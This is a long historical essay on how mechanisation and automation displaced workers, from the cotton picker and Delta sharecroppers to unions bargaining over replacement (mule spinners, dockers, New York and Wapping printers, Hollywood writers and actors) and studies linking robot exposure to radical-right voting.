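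On plantations, a landowner typically gave a sharecropping family a house, a plot, tools and the use of a mule, and took half the crop. The southern states had about 776,000 sharecroppers in 1930. White croppers were as numerous as Black ones across the region, but most croppers in the richest cotton areas, such as the Mississippi Delta, were Black.

Tractors could replace mules and much of the spring labor, but people still picked the cotton by hand in autumn. A landowner who let his workers go in spring might not find enough at harvest, so he had a reason to keep sharecroppers, and tractors spread slowly in the South. From 1933, crop payments weakened that reason because he could collect money for leaving land unplanted and dismiss the family who had farmed it.

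The mechanical cotton picker almost entirely eliminated the need for hand pickers. In 1944 the Hopson plantation in the Mississippi Delta demonstrated machines that each did the work of about fifty pickers. The owner calculated that picking a bale cost about $5 by machine and $39 by hand. Machines harvested less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950, about half in 1960 and nearly all of it by 1970. The number of sharecroppers had fallen to about 121,000 by 1959.

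Wartime factories had drawn many people out of the South before the mechanical picker spread, and landowners bought the machines partly because labour had become scarce. The economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev estimated in 1986 that better pay elsewhere explained most of the decline in hand picking. But the machine left the remaining workers with less bargaining power than the shortage would otherwise have given them, because a landowner who could buy one no longer had to match factory wages.

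### Why landowners stopped opposing welfare

From the 1890s, southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and whites-only primaries to keep Black citizens from voting, and many poor whites lost the vote too. Because the Democrats faced almost no opposition, their members of Congress stayed in office for decades and chaired powerful committees. Landowners and merchants in plantation counties controlled the party, according to *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*.

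In that book, the economic historians Alston and Ferrie (1999) argue that landowners used this power to stop the federal government from helping their workers. They start with the difficulty of supervising people spread over many small plots. An owner needed workers who would do the job well without being watched and stay until harvest. He secured their loyalty partly through paternalism, an unwritten bargain in which workers gave faithful service in return for help they could not easily buy. He might lend money, pay a doctor, look after the old or protect a worker from violence.

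Suppose a family will stay only if the arrangement is worth $300 a year. The landowner provides $220 in crops and cash. His other help costs him $20 but is worth $80 to a family that can get it nowhere else. If a federal pension and a fair court reduce the value of that help to $10, he has to pay another $70 in cash to keep the family, even if Washington pays for the entire pension.

A landowner's protection was valuable to Black workers largely because they had no civil rights. A review by the Independent Institute points out that the dangers they needed protection from came from laws and customs that the landowners' own class had encouraged. After the Civil War, planters used vagrancy laws and terror to hold down the cost of labour, and their successors had a similar interest in keeping workers dependent on a patron.

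Alston and Ferrie (1985), in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture*, attribute southern resistance to welfare in the 1930s to the desire for cheap and dependent farm labour. This desire helps explain why the Social Security Act of 1935 left farm and domestic workers out of old-age and unemployment insurance. Most Black workers in the South had one of these two kinds of job.

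Once machines did the picking, landowners had little reason to pay for workers' loyalty or to keep out government aid that might replace it. Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, date the change to the mechanisation of the harvest in the 1950s. In 1964 congressional committees dominated by southerners let through both the Food Stamp Act and the Economic Opportunity Act, the centrepiece of President Lyndon Johnson's "War on Poverty". Most of the new spending went to northern cities, which would encourage more Black southerners to leave. Federal programmes could also relieve landowners of any obligation to support old workers.

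The theory explains why landowners' opposition weakened, but it explains some of the laws less well. Treasury officials favored leaving farm workers out of old-age insurance in 1935 because payroll taxes would have been hard to collect from so many small employers. Congress extended the program to regular farm workers in 1950, before the mechanical cotton picker had spread very far. Many white southerners also opposed welfare for Black people whether or not they employed any.

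Landowners who no longer needed workers were not always willing to see them fed, and some local officials used welfare as a weapon. In the winter of 1962–63, Leflore County in the Delta stopped distributing free federal food to about 22,000 people, most of them Black, while civil rights workers were registering voters there.

### The fear of becoming expendable

Two writers of the 1960s thought this indifference could spread to the whole country. James Boggs, a Black car worker born in Alabama, had spent more than twenty years at Chrysler in Detroit. In *The American Revolution: Pages from a Negro Worker's Notebook* (1963), he argued that automation was creating "outsiders", people the economy would never have jobs for. Earlier generations had moved from farms to factories, but he saw nowhere for the next one to go. He expected unions to protect members with seniority and do little for young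 people who had never been hired. Boggs wanted everyone to have a right to a living without work, and he thought the outsiders would have to win it themselves.

Sidney Willhelm, a white sociologist, was more pessimistic. In *Who Needs the Negro?* (1970), he argued that white Americans had exploited Black people but had a reason to keep them alive and nearby because they needed their labour, and that automation was removing this need. He compared Black Americans' prospects with those of Native Americans, whom the United States had confined to reservations because it wanted their land rather than their work. Civil rights laws did not reassure him, because an employer with no jobs to offer could treat everyone equally and still leave Black workers without work.

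Black southerners gained political influence even as cotton-harvesting machines reduced the demand for their labour, which suggests that political rights did not depend on that demand. Congress banned segregation in public places and discrimination in employment in 1964, and in 1965 it suspended literacy tests and sent federal officials to register voters. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black adults who were registered to vote rose from about 7% in 1964 to about 60% in 1967.

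The supporters of these rights had sources of power other than farm labour. Landowners did not grant the rights once they stopped needing workers, and only one of the 21 Democratic senators from the former Confederate states voted for the Civil Rights Act. Between 1940 and 1970, the share of Black Americans living in the South fell from 77% to 53%, and those who moved north could vote in states where elections were often close. Within the South, people organised through churches, colleges and civil rights groups. During the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, they used their power as customers.

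Mechanisation may even have helped farm workers politically by weakening landowners' hold over them. When Fannie Lou Hamer, who had worked on a Mississippi Delta plantation for eighteen years, tried to register to vote in 1962, the owner told her to withdraw her application or leave, a threat he could not make to workers who had already moved to Chicago.

But these gains do not fully answer Boggs and Willhelm, who worried about a country that needed almost nobody's unskilled labour. Most of the migrants had found work, at least at first, and their wages helped pay for churches, unions and campaigns. The people still in the Delta in the late 1960s were closer to what the two writers feared. In 1966 Congress extended the minimum wage to workers on large farms, starting in February 1967, and many planters replaced their remaining field hands with machines and weedkiller. Senators who visited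 that April found children going hungry. The visits led to national pressure for cheaper food stamps, so even people with almost no bargaining power could get help when they had allies elsewhere.

Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington found in *Valuing the Vote* (2014) that the vote also brought more state money to counties with larger Black populations after the Voting Rights Act ended literacy tests. The number of Black elected officials nationwide rose from about 1,500 in 1970 to about 9,000 in 2000.

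Willhelm was closer to the truth about jobs and confinement. Black unemployment stayed at roughly twice the white rate for decades. The state and federal prison population rose from about 200,000 in 1970 to nearly 1.4 million in 2000, when almost half of prisoners were Black. The right to vote did not prevent this increase. Harsher sentencing laws were a major cause, so falling demand for labour does not fully explain it.

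In 1966 Boggs and his wife, the philosopher Grace Lee Boggs, predicted that Black Americans would soon be able to govern the cities where they were becoming a majority. Detroit elected its first Black mayor, Coleman Young, in 1973. By then the city had been losing factories and taxpayers for more than twenty years, and Young had to cut services and lay off city workers within a few years of taking office.

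## Unions that bargained over their members' replacement, 1830–2026

By the late 1960s, planters in the Mississippi Delta no longer needed most of their field hands. Some unions bargained while employers still needed their members to run the old equipment or accept the new. Railway telegraphers and firemen had the help of federal law. Mule spinners, dockers, printers, screenwriters and actors relied more on their ability to stop production, and what they got depended heavily on when they bargained.

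### The price of consent

A union whose members are being replaced can sell its consent to the change. Suppose a stoppage costs a company $50,000 a day, and the company needs ten days to get replacement machines or workers going. Forcing the change through would cost it $500,000, so it will pay the union at most that much to agree. If the replacements can start at once, the union's consent is worth almost nothing to the company.

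The price may be even lower. If the union's strike fund would run out after six days, the company risks losing only $300,000. If the machine would save only $200,000 over its lifetime, the company will do without it rather than pay more than that. The union then keeps the old jobs for a while but receives no payment.

A wage depends on what the work is worth each week, but workers sell their consent to being replaced only once, and its price can be high even when their skill will soon be worthless. That price falls by $50,000 for every day the company cuts from its preparations, so the company has good reason to prepare in secret. Mill owners hardly needed the consent of handloom weavers, because they could install power looms without employing any of them.

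### Mule spinners

The spinning mule drew out and twisted cotton on hundreds of spindles, which sat on a carriage that rolled several feet out and back. On early mules, the spinner pushed the carriage back by hand while guiding the yarn onto the spindles. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning*, which draws on the mill owner Samuel Oldknow's records from 1788 to 1792, concludes that men took over this work mainly because of their strength. Larger mules were harder to push, but they made it easier to spin the fine yarns that earned the highest piece rates.

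Mule spinners struck often in the 1820s, and mill owners asked the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts for a machine that could replace the spinners. He patented his self-acting mule in 1825 and an improved version in 1830, which moved the carriage in and out and wound the yarn by itself. Andrew Ure, a writer who championed factory owners, predicted in 1835 that the machine would restore order among the workers. Employers hoped to put women or boys in charge of it at much lower pay.

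In Lancashire, the centre of the industry, men kept the job. Each of these "minders" usually ran a pair of mules with two assistants called piecers, who joined broken threads. The employer paid the minder by output, and the minder paid the piecers a fixed wage out of his earnings. From the 1870s, lists negotiated for whole districts set the piece rates. The Oldham list based pay on the size and speed of the mules, and gave the minder half the gain when the mules ran faster than a standard speed. In 1893, after a twenty-week lockout, the two sides agreed to limit general pay changes to 5% a year.

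The economic historian William Lazonick (1979) argued that employers kept the minders because they were useful as managers. A minder recruited and trained his piecers, and payment by output gave him a reason to keep them working hard. An employer who replaced him with someone cheaper would have had to pay an overseer as well. Lancashire also had many competing firms, so one that fought its minders could lose orders to its neighbours. The minders used this time to build a lasting union, which they had not managed before about 1850.

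Mary Freifeld (1986) replied that the job had never become unskilled. Despite its name, the self-acting mule needed constant adjustment as yarn built up on the spindles, and the minder had to allow for differences in the cotton. Men learned these skills as piecers. Women had mostly lost their place in mule spinning before the new machine arrived, so employers who wanted to hire them found few with the training.

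Evidence from Glasgow partly supports Lazonick. Employers there defeated the spinners' union in 1837 and later put women on many of their self-acting mules. Women could evidently do the work where the union could not keep them out, though male overseers may have supplied some of the skill. Physical strength cannot explain why Lancashire was different, because the spinner no longer had to push the carriage. If Lazonick is right, the Lancashire spinners lost much of their skill's value and became valuable for managing other people instead. They are a poor example of surviving skill devaluation if Freifeld is right, since they kept most of that value.

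This arrangement hurt the piecers, who could do much of a minder's work but earned far less, and most of whom never became minders. In a hypothetical mill with 50 minders who each stay for 25 years, two posts would open each year. If the mill's 100 piecers each waited ten years for promotion, ten would reach the end of their wait each year, and eight of them would not get a post.

The minders also had a political voice that handloom weavers never had. Their union's secretary, James Mawdsley, served on a royal commission on labour and stood for Parliament in Oldham in 1899 as a Conservative alongside Winston Churchill, though both lost. The union lasted until 1970. By then, foreign competition and ring spinning, a simpler process run mostly by women, had destroyed nearly all its members' jobs.

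### Dockers on the west coast

Before shipping containers, gangs of dockers loaded ships largely by hand. On the American west coast, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union had won rules that limited the weight of each sling load, fixed the size of gangs and sometimes required dockers to put cargo down and pick it up again. Employers could not scrap these rules without a fight, because the union could close every major port on the coast.

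The union gave up most of the rules in October 1960. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods, introduce labour-saving machines and stop hiring "unnecessary men". Employers could bring a machine and its driver into a ship's hold and send a man out, as long as four remained. If the two sides disagreed on how many people a new method needed, the employer's number applied until the dispute procedure produced a ruling. The union kept the right to object to unsafe work or an excessive load on any individual.

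In return, employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million already set aside, the fund came to $29 million. It would top up dockers' weekly pay if the new methods reduced their hours, but not if trade declined, and it paid for benefits such as early retirement. Only "present fully registered" dockers and clerks qualified. This excluded everyone who joined later, as well as partly registered men, who got the work left after fully registered men had chosen.

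The employers were also paying to avoid stoppages. They could withhold up to $13,650 for each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement, nearly one day's share of the $5 million they paid each year.

Trade grew so quickly in the 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, that employers never had to pay the wage guarantee. In 1971, as containers spread, the union demanded a full week's work or pay and a larger share of container packing. Its members struck for 134 days before winning a weekly pay guarantee.

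The dockers who remained were very well paid. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) reports average earnings of $225,848 for fully registered longshore workers paid for at least 2,000 hours a year. The association represents employers, who have reason to advertise high pay, and the average excludes people who could not get that many hours. The union still bargains for about 22,000 people.

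The west-coast dockworkers' union has found its original concession on automation hard to reverse. S&P Global reports that in the 2023 contract talks, the union had less success making up for what it had already conceded, though the deal did specify how many mechanics would work at automated terminals.

### The east-coast strike of 2024

The east-coast union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), tried to avoid such concessions. In October 2024 its members shut down container shipping on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts for three days, their first strike along the whole coast since 1977. Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) puts the number of strikers at 45,000, while Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* puts it at 20,000. The strikers went back to work after being promised a 62% raise over six years, which would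 raise the top hourly rate from $39 to $63, but automation was still unsettled. After talks on automation broke down in November, the ILA told its members that full and partial automation both replaced jobs, and that it would accept new technology only with "a human being" in control.

The January 2025 deal was a compromise. According to Labor Notes, it kept a ban on equipment "devoid of human interaction", and an arbitrator decides if the two sides cannot agree on any other new technology. Employers may install semi-automated cranes, but they must add one job for each semi-automated crane, including those already in use. The *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) from USMX, the employers' alliance, keeps the rest of the 2018 contract and runs until 30 September 2030.

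At a semi-automated terminal in New Jersey, one operator can handle several cranes by video. The added jobs there will be in maintenance, and Labor Notes expects them to replace only some of the lost work. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes over the next several years. The rule of one added job per crane would create 36 jobs there, but it would not stop ports from installing more cranes.

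The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* contrasts the union president's claim of "full protections against automation" with the union's earlier refusal to accept even semi-automation. Members did not seem to mind, since nearly 99% of those who voted approved the contract, according to Fortune (2025).

The union's finances may have made the compromise easier. Since 1960, shippers have paid dockers a "container royalty" on each ton of cargo to compensate for work lost to containers. The new contract stopped employers from keeping half of the royalties above a certain tonnage. The union collects 10% of members' royalties in dues but only 0.9% of their ordinary pay, so its leaders have an interest in the volume of cargo as well as the number of dockers employed.

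Control of the ports also gave the union political influence. President Biden refused to use his legal power to halt the strike. The union's president, Harold Daggett, and his son, its vice-president, then met President-elect Trump, who publicly supported their opposition to automation.

### New York's newspaper printers

Newspaper printers in New York set type on Linotypes, keyboard machines that cast each line in hot metal. By the early 1960s, computers could prepare type much faster, and non-union papers such as the Los Angeles Times quickly installed them. In December 1962 the printers' local union, known as Big Six, struck four New York papers, and the owners of the others shut theirs down in support of the struck papers. The printers held out for 114 days (Sherman, 2012, *The Long Goodbye*). Members of their national union voted by nearly three to one to give up 3% of their earnings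 to replenish the strike fund.

The settlement raised printers' pay by $12.63 a week; publishers had offered $9.20. It also let publishers use computer-prepared tape if they shared the savings. In 1965 the papers conceded more, bargaining away their right to new forms of automation, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*.

The union was in a strong position but could still ask too much. Around that time Dorothy Schiff, owner of the struggling New York Post, installed an IBM computer that could prepare 2,000 lines an hour, in theory ten times as many as a Linotype operator. Time's *A Concession to Dolly* reports that Bertram Powers, the local's president, demanded half the wage savings before his members would run it. Schiff decided the paper could not afford this and got rid of the computer, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*. The printers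 kept their work but received no share of any savings. The journalists' union was alarmed, because its members would lose their jobs too if papers closed. Four of the city's seven papers had closed by 1967, though television and falling advertising were also to blame.

In July 1974 the Times, the Daily News and other papers effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, in return for the right to automate typesetting (History of Information, *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*). Big Six members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41 (Time, *New York Goes Modern*). The papers gave this guarantee even though the union's consent should have been worth very little to them by then. When Big Six struck the Daily News that May, the paper went on printing two million copies a day without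 the union's members.

The publishers may have found the deal affordable, though Sherman treats it as a remarkable feat by Powers. Sherman describes most of the strikers of 1962 as men in their forties. By 1974 many would have been within ten or fifteen years of retirement, so a promise of lifetime employment became cheaper every year. The publishers also avoided a long dispute over equipment they were eager to use. The Times last used Linotypes to set an edition in July 1978.

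The contract protected the printers who voted for it and left almost no openings for younger ones. Big Six shrank as its members retired, and in 1987 the national printers' union merged into the Communications Workers of America. In 2012 the Times still employed one printer covered by the guarantee. Such guarantees could be valuable even after the union had lost its strength. In Detroit, where about 90 printers had lifetime guarantees, a contract signed after the newspaper strike of the 1990s offered them $70,000 each to retire early, according to the CWA.

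### Wapping

Printers on London's national newspapers had even more control over their work. Their two main unions, SOGAT and the NGA, decided who filled production jobs and how many people worked each shift. In 1978–79, printers at The Times held out for a year against staff cuts and letting journalists type articles directly into the system, and they won. Blissett's *Fatally Divided?* also describes a national union policy, similar to the New York agreement, of offering more flexible working in return for job security. SOGAT's workplace branches at the London papers refused to carry it out.

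Rupert Murdoch's company, News International, was meanwhile equipping a plant at Wapping in east London. It said the plant was for a new newspaper, but it was secretly negotiating with the electricians' union for a workforce to replace the printers. In early September 1985 someone smuggled out a trial copy of The Sun printed there.

Blissett considers this the printers' last good chance to strike. Wapping could not yet produce all of the company's papers, and Murdoch, who had just bought Twentieth Century Fox, could not have afforded to lose his British newspaper income for more than a few days. But one group of printers rejected a 24-hour stoppage by 520 votes to 306. Some doubted that the national union would support them if the company locked them out. Others did not believe the evidence about Wapping because they distrusted the union officials who had brought it.

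Several historians think the unions would have lost whatever they did, because of the new technology and hostile laws. Blissett relies partly on interviews conducted a decade or more later with people who had reason to blame each other. But managers he interviewed also said a strike in autumn 1985 would have won concessions, including jobs at Wapping and continued union recognition. Even with those concessions, the new equipment would have eliminated many jobs.

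By January 1986 the substitutes were ready. Murdoch told the unions that at least 4,000 jobs would go. The printers went on strike on 24 January, and the next day the company dismissed all 5,500 strikers. Under a 1982 law, it owed them no redundancy compensation because it had dismissed everyone on strike. According to the TUC's *The Wapping Dispute*, 670 new printers did work that 6,800 people had done before.

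The dismissed printers could still disrupt distribution. Mass pickets delayed delivery lorries, and in Liverpool and Glasgow union members at newspaper wholesalers refused to handle Murdoch's papers. He asked the prime minister and home secretary for help, and the police then worked hard to get the lorries out on time. In February the High Court seized SOGAT's assets because the boycott was unlawful, and in May the union ended the boycott to recover its assets.

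By then the papers had lost readers and advertising, and Murdoch offered redundancy pay, a chance for strikers to work at Wapping, a review of union recognition after a year, and an old printing works. So the strikers' disruption could still win an offer four months after the company had replaced them. SOGAT members rejected the offer by 2,081 votes to 1,415, and later rejected a slightly better one by a wider margin.

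That autumn SOGAT asked its members to pay 58 pence a week each to support the strikers. They voted against it by 51,187 to 44,265, unlike the American printers who had voted to fund New York's strike in 1963. Both unions gave up the strike in February 1987. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Murdoch's latest court action could have led to the seizure of their assets and probable bankruptcy. The strikers could apply for the compensation in his last offer, but the unions had lost all recognition at the company.

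Most national newspaper publishers then stopped recognising the print unions too. The unions merged with each other and, after two more mergers, became part of Unite in 2007. In Australia, Murdoch's company had introduced similar technology by negotiating with the printers' union. The union kept its recognition and won large voluntary severance payments, so an employer did not have to get rid of the union to use machinery that required fewer printers.

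### Screenwriters and actors

Screenwriters began bargaining over AI well before it could replace them outright. In *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), the television writer Mike Schur worries that studios might tell writers "we don't need you" before the next contract talks in 2026. A more immediate fear was that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them, at much lower pay.

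The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days in 2023. The resulting contract prevents studios from treating AI output as a writer's work, so they cannot use an AI draft to reduce a human writer's pay or credit. Studios also cannot force writers to use AI, and must tell them when material they are given was generated by it. The contract set minimum staff numbers for writers' rooms (Rutgers SMLR) and left the guild free to challenge the use of scripts to train AI (DLA Piper, 2023). Actors, who struck the same year, won the right to consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of them.

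Suppose a first draft pays $100,000 and a revision $30,000. Without the clause, a studio could generate the draft with AI and pay a writer $30,000 to revise it. Under the contract, that writer gets $100,000, so the studio saves nothing unless it can do without a writer, and the clause does not require it to hire one.

In 2026 the studios were still willing to pay for agreement, but the unions gained only modest new protection against AI. According to the WGA (2026), the writers' new contract keeps the 2023 rules. Studios must now also notify the guild in writing if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the terms, including payment for writers, but it has no right to refuse the license. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the guild's summary "fairly light" on AI.

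The writers' more urgent problem was that Hollywood was making less, so fewer of them had work and their health fund was in trouble. The 2026 contract should bring the fund at least $321 million more, including $280 million in new money from the studios. According to WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026), the guild accepted a four-year term instead of the usual three to get this money. Most minimum rates will rise by about 11% over those four years, compared with 13% over the three years of the previous contract.

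Actors also agreed to a four-year contract. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reports that more than 90% of those who voted were in favour, but only about 19% of eligible members voted. Union leaders said the deal protected members against synthetic actors created by AI. The studios had proposed the extra year for stability, according to the actors' union (SAG-AFTRA, 2026). Directors ratified their own four-year contract that June (Ray, 2026, *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*), and actors in television animation ratified theirs in October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

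The extra year could weaken the unions. Writers' and actors' contracts now run until mid-2030, and the unions have little chance to ask for more before then, however much AI improves. If studios can make films and series with few writers or actors by that time, they will need the unions' consent much less than they did in 2026.

### Who was protected

| Union and date | What it accepted | Whom the deal protected | Chances for newcomers | The union afterwards |
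|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancashire mule spinners, from the 1830s | Self-acting mules | All minders, through pay lists | Poor for most piecers | Strong until the industry declined |
| West-coast dockers, 1960 | Machines and smaller gangs | Fully registered workers | Good pay for those who got in | Still strong |
| New York printers, 1974 | Automated typesetting | 1,785 printers and substitutes | Almost none | Shrank and merged |
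| London printers, 1986–87 | Nothing before dismissal | Nobody, apart from compensation | None through the union | Lost recognition and merged |
| East-coast dockers, 2025 | Semi-automated cranes | Current workers, plus one new job per crane | Some new jobs | Still strong |
| Writers and actors, 2023–26 | AI under set conditions | Anyone hired under the contracts | Open, but no promise of work | Contracts run to 2030 |

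Only the west-coast dockers of 1960 and the New York printers limited their main guarantees to people already in the trade, yet the dockers' union stayed strong and the printers' union did not. One reason is that world trade grew so much that the ports still needed workers, even though each ton of cargo took far less labour. The dockers' union also kept its right to represent whoever did the remaining work. In contrast, New York's papers needed hardly any new printers, and journalists, who belonged to another union, could type their own articles.

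A guarantee to a named person ends when that person retires, while a rule about the work, such as a pay list, a minimum crew or one job per crane, also covers the next person to do it. Unions that want to last should therefore prefer rules about the work, but only current members vote on a contract. A 55-year-old printer was clearly better off with a job for life than with a rule that might help somebody hired in 1990. Employers may also prefer personal guarantees, because the cost ends when the people who hold them leave.

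The New York printers made a good bargain for themselves, and the London printers would probably have been better off with something similar. But a union that bargains this way gives up its future members, along with the dues and numbers that made politicians pay attention. In 1963 New York's mayor and the state's governor both tried to help settle the printers' strike. By the 1980s, the printers with guaranteed jobs could no longer shut down the city's newspapers.

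## Automation and voting, 1990–2026

Nearly all the American and western European workers who lost their jobs to industrial robots and computers from the 1990s onwards could vote, as could the printers who could no longer stop a newspaper by striking. Most handloom weavers could not vote, and the farm labourers of 1830 rioted instead of voting. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) ask whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if ordinary workers had been able to vote.

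Voters who dislike a machine can get a government to restrain it only if workers vote differently because of automation and the parties they support then do something about it. There is fairly good evidence for the first step, but much less for the second.

### Robots and the 2016 election

Frey and colleagues tested whether robots helped Donald Trump win the US presidential election of 2016. They divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and gave each a score for its exposure to robots between 2011 and 2015:

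**exposure = sum, over all industries, of (industry's share of local jobs × robots it added nationally per thousand workers)**

If a tenth of an area's workers make cars, carmakers add 15 robots per thousand workers, and the area's other industries add none, the area's exposure is 1.5. The average exposure was 0.82.

They then compared these scores with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote since 2012 in 3,108 counties. In the simplest comparison, each extra point of exposure was associated with a gain of about 2 percentage points for Trump. The gain fell to about 0.5 points after they controlled for education, race, Chinese imports, the importance of manufacturing and differences between states.

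Local shocks unrelated to robots could still have distorted this result. Frey and colleagues therefore used each area's mix of industries in 1980 as an instrument, since events just before the election could not have affected it. This raised the estimate to 1.3 points, with a margin of error from about 0.6 to 2.1. A second instrument, based on robot adoption in Europe, was too weak to be conclusive once they included all the controls.

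Using the 1.3-point estimate, they calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won if exposure to robots had grown 95% less. She would have carried Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, but Pennsylvania by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Using the 0.5-point estimate, she would have carried only Michigan of the three, and Trump would still have won by 290 electoral votes to 248. Robots probably helped Trump, but whether they decided the election depends on which estimate one uses. Two of the three researchers had funding from the bank Citi.

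County results also cannot reveal who changed their minds. The extra Trump voters may have been displaced workers, or their neighbours and local shopkeepers.

### Exposed voters in western Europe

Surveys of individuals can deal with that problem, but they can misclassify people who have already lost jobs to automation. If a welder loses his job to a robot and becomes a security guard, researchers who measure risk by current job will count him as safe, although he is the kind of person they want to study.

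In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the labour market before robots. They used these probabilities to average scores for how easily machines could do each job, then multiplied the result by the pace of robot adoption in that person's country and year. In a simplified example, a man equally likely to have worked in a factory (score 0.8) or a shop (score 0.4) would have a personal score of 0.6. His exposure would double if his country adopted robots twice as fast, whatever job he held by then.

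In 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, people more exposed to automation gave more support to the radical right, meaning parties that oppose immigration and are hostile to the political establishment. Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job* puts the effect at 2.8 percentage points, which is large relative to a baseline of 4.8%. Anelli and colleagues found that exposure also raised support for the radical left, but by less.

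European Social Survey data from 11 countries, collected between about 2012 and 2017, show a similar pattern with a simpler measure of automation risk, which scores each occupation from 0 to 1 based on the tasks its workers say they do. People in occupations that scored 0.6 were about 4 percentage points more likely to have voted for the radical right than people in occupations that scored 0, and 16 points less likely to have voted for the mainstream right. Many of them must have backed other parties or not voted. This is a correlation, and the measure gives everyone in an occupation the same risk, even though their work may differ a good deal.

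Some workers exposed to automation seem to have lost faith in voting. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the robot research, found that exposed people were less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. *Engaged Robots, and Disengaged Workers* (González-Rostani, 2022), a conference draft covering 23 European countries, links technological change to political apathy.

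### Fear of losing status

The poorest workers were not the most likely to turn to the radical right. In the 11-country data, the link between automation risk and radical-right voting was strongest among people who said they were "coping" on their present income. There was no reliable link among those who found it difficult to manage, and the worst off in risky jobs were the most likely to abstain. Similarly, in the French presidential election of 2012, the radical-right candidate Marine Le Pen won 35% of manual workers in secure circumstances but 20% of those in insecure ones.

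The political scientist Thomas Kurer explains this pattern in terms of social status. People who are just managing still have a respected place in society and can see how they might lose it. Radical-right parties promise to restore an older order in which that place was safe. Using surveys that followed the same people in Germany, Switzerland and Britain from the 1990s to 2014, Kurer concluded that fear of social decline drove support for these parties more than job loss did. Kurer and Palier (2019) accordingly see an unprotected lower middle class as a group that could change elections.

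If this is right, unemployment benefit will do little to win such voters back, because it replaces their wages but not their standing. The weavers E. P. Thompson described may have made a similar judgement when they stayed at their looms to avoid becoming servants.

Status probably does not explain everything. Anelli and colleagues found that exposure to robots still predicted radical-right support after they allowed for people's sense of threatened status. Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right?* takes this to mean that losing economic standing matters in its own right. According to Jacobs and Kayser's *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* (2025), perhaps the most consistent economic finding in this field is that unemployed people are especially likely to vote for the far right. One would not expect this if fear mattered so much more than experience.

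Jacobs and Kayser also object to how earlier researchers studied status. Many looked at a single election or asked people how they felt about their position, and neither method can show whether that position had changed. Many also confused the effect of losing status with the effect of where a person started or ended up. Suppose 5% of people from stable professional families vote for the far right, as do 15% of people from stable working-class families. If both classes equally influence professionals' sons who now work in warehouses, about 10% of these men would be expected to vote for the far right. If 14% do, the other 4 points may come from the loss of status itself.

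A study that used a model of this kind on 11 countries between 2002 and 2020 found that people in lower-status occupations than their parents were more likely to vote for the far right. Rising above one's parents made little difference. This supports the idea that losing status matters, though the study measured actual loss between generations rather than fear of future loss. Such loss was only weakly related to hostility towards immigrants as such, and more strongly related to distrust of the political system and worries about immigration's economic effects.

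None of this explains why anxious workers turned right rather than left. Stanig, one of the researchers who studied robots, suspects that the decline of trade unions is part of the reason, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. His team was still collecting data to test this when he said so. A union would have given these workers an explanation of their troubles and a way to bargain, as the dockers' union did for its members.

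### What voters wanted from governments

In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey cited by Frey and colleagues, 58% of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can give to machines, even when the machines are better and cheaper. Trump had promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing but had barely mentioned technology, so workers who voted for him because of robots were not choosing a policy on robots. Le Pen, by contrast, said in 2017 that fears about robots were legitimate.

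Radical-right parties kept growing after the period these studies cover, though automation is at most one of many causes. Austria's Freedom Party rose from 16% of the vote in 2019 to 29% in 2024, and the Alternative for Germany rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025, according to *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe*.

Government budget decisions also affected these votes. Baccini and Sattler (2020) studied elections in Western countries since the early 1990s and compared districts before and after governments cut spending or raised taxes to reduce deficits. Such austerity increased support for populist parties in economically vulnerable regions and had little effect elsewhere. So exposed workers responded to policy, at least when it made them worse off. The result also means governments imposed austerity on regions already losing jobs, even though people there could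 vote.

### How parties talk about AI and work

Most research on automation and politics assumes that machines displace workers first and parties then argue about benefits and retraining. With AI, parties have started arguing before they know who the losers will be. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 to find out what parties were proposing.

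They first searched for words connected with AI and automation in each language, which produced 19,411 speeches. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to pick out the 5,317 that connected the technology with work, and to classify whether each speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and which of four kinds of response the speaker proposed. These were compensation (income support, redistribution and shorter working hours), training (preparing people for new tasks), enablement and investment (helping firms and public bodies to adopt AI), and regulation and restriction (from workers' rights over automated decisions to outright bans). They did not tell the model the speaker's party, so it could not simply assign parties the views people expect of them.

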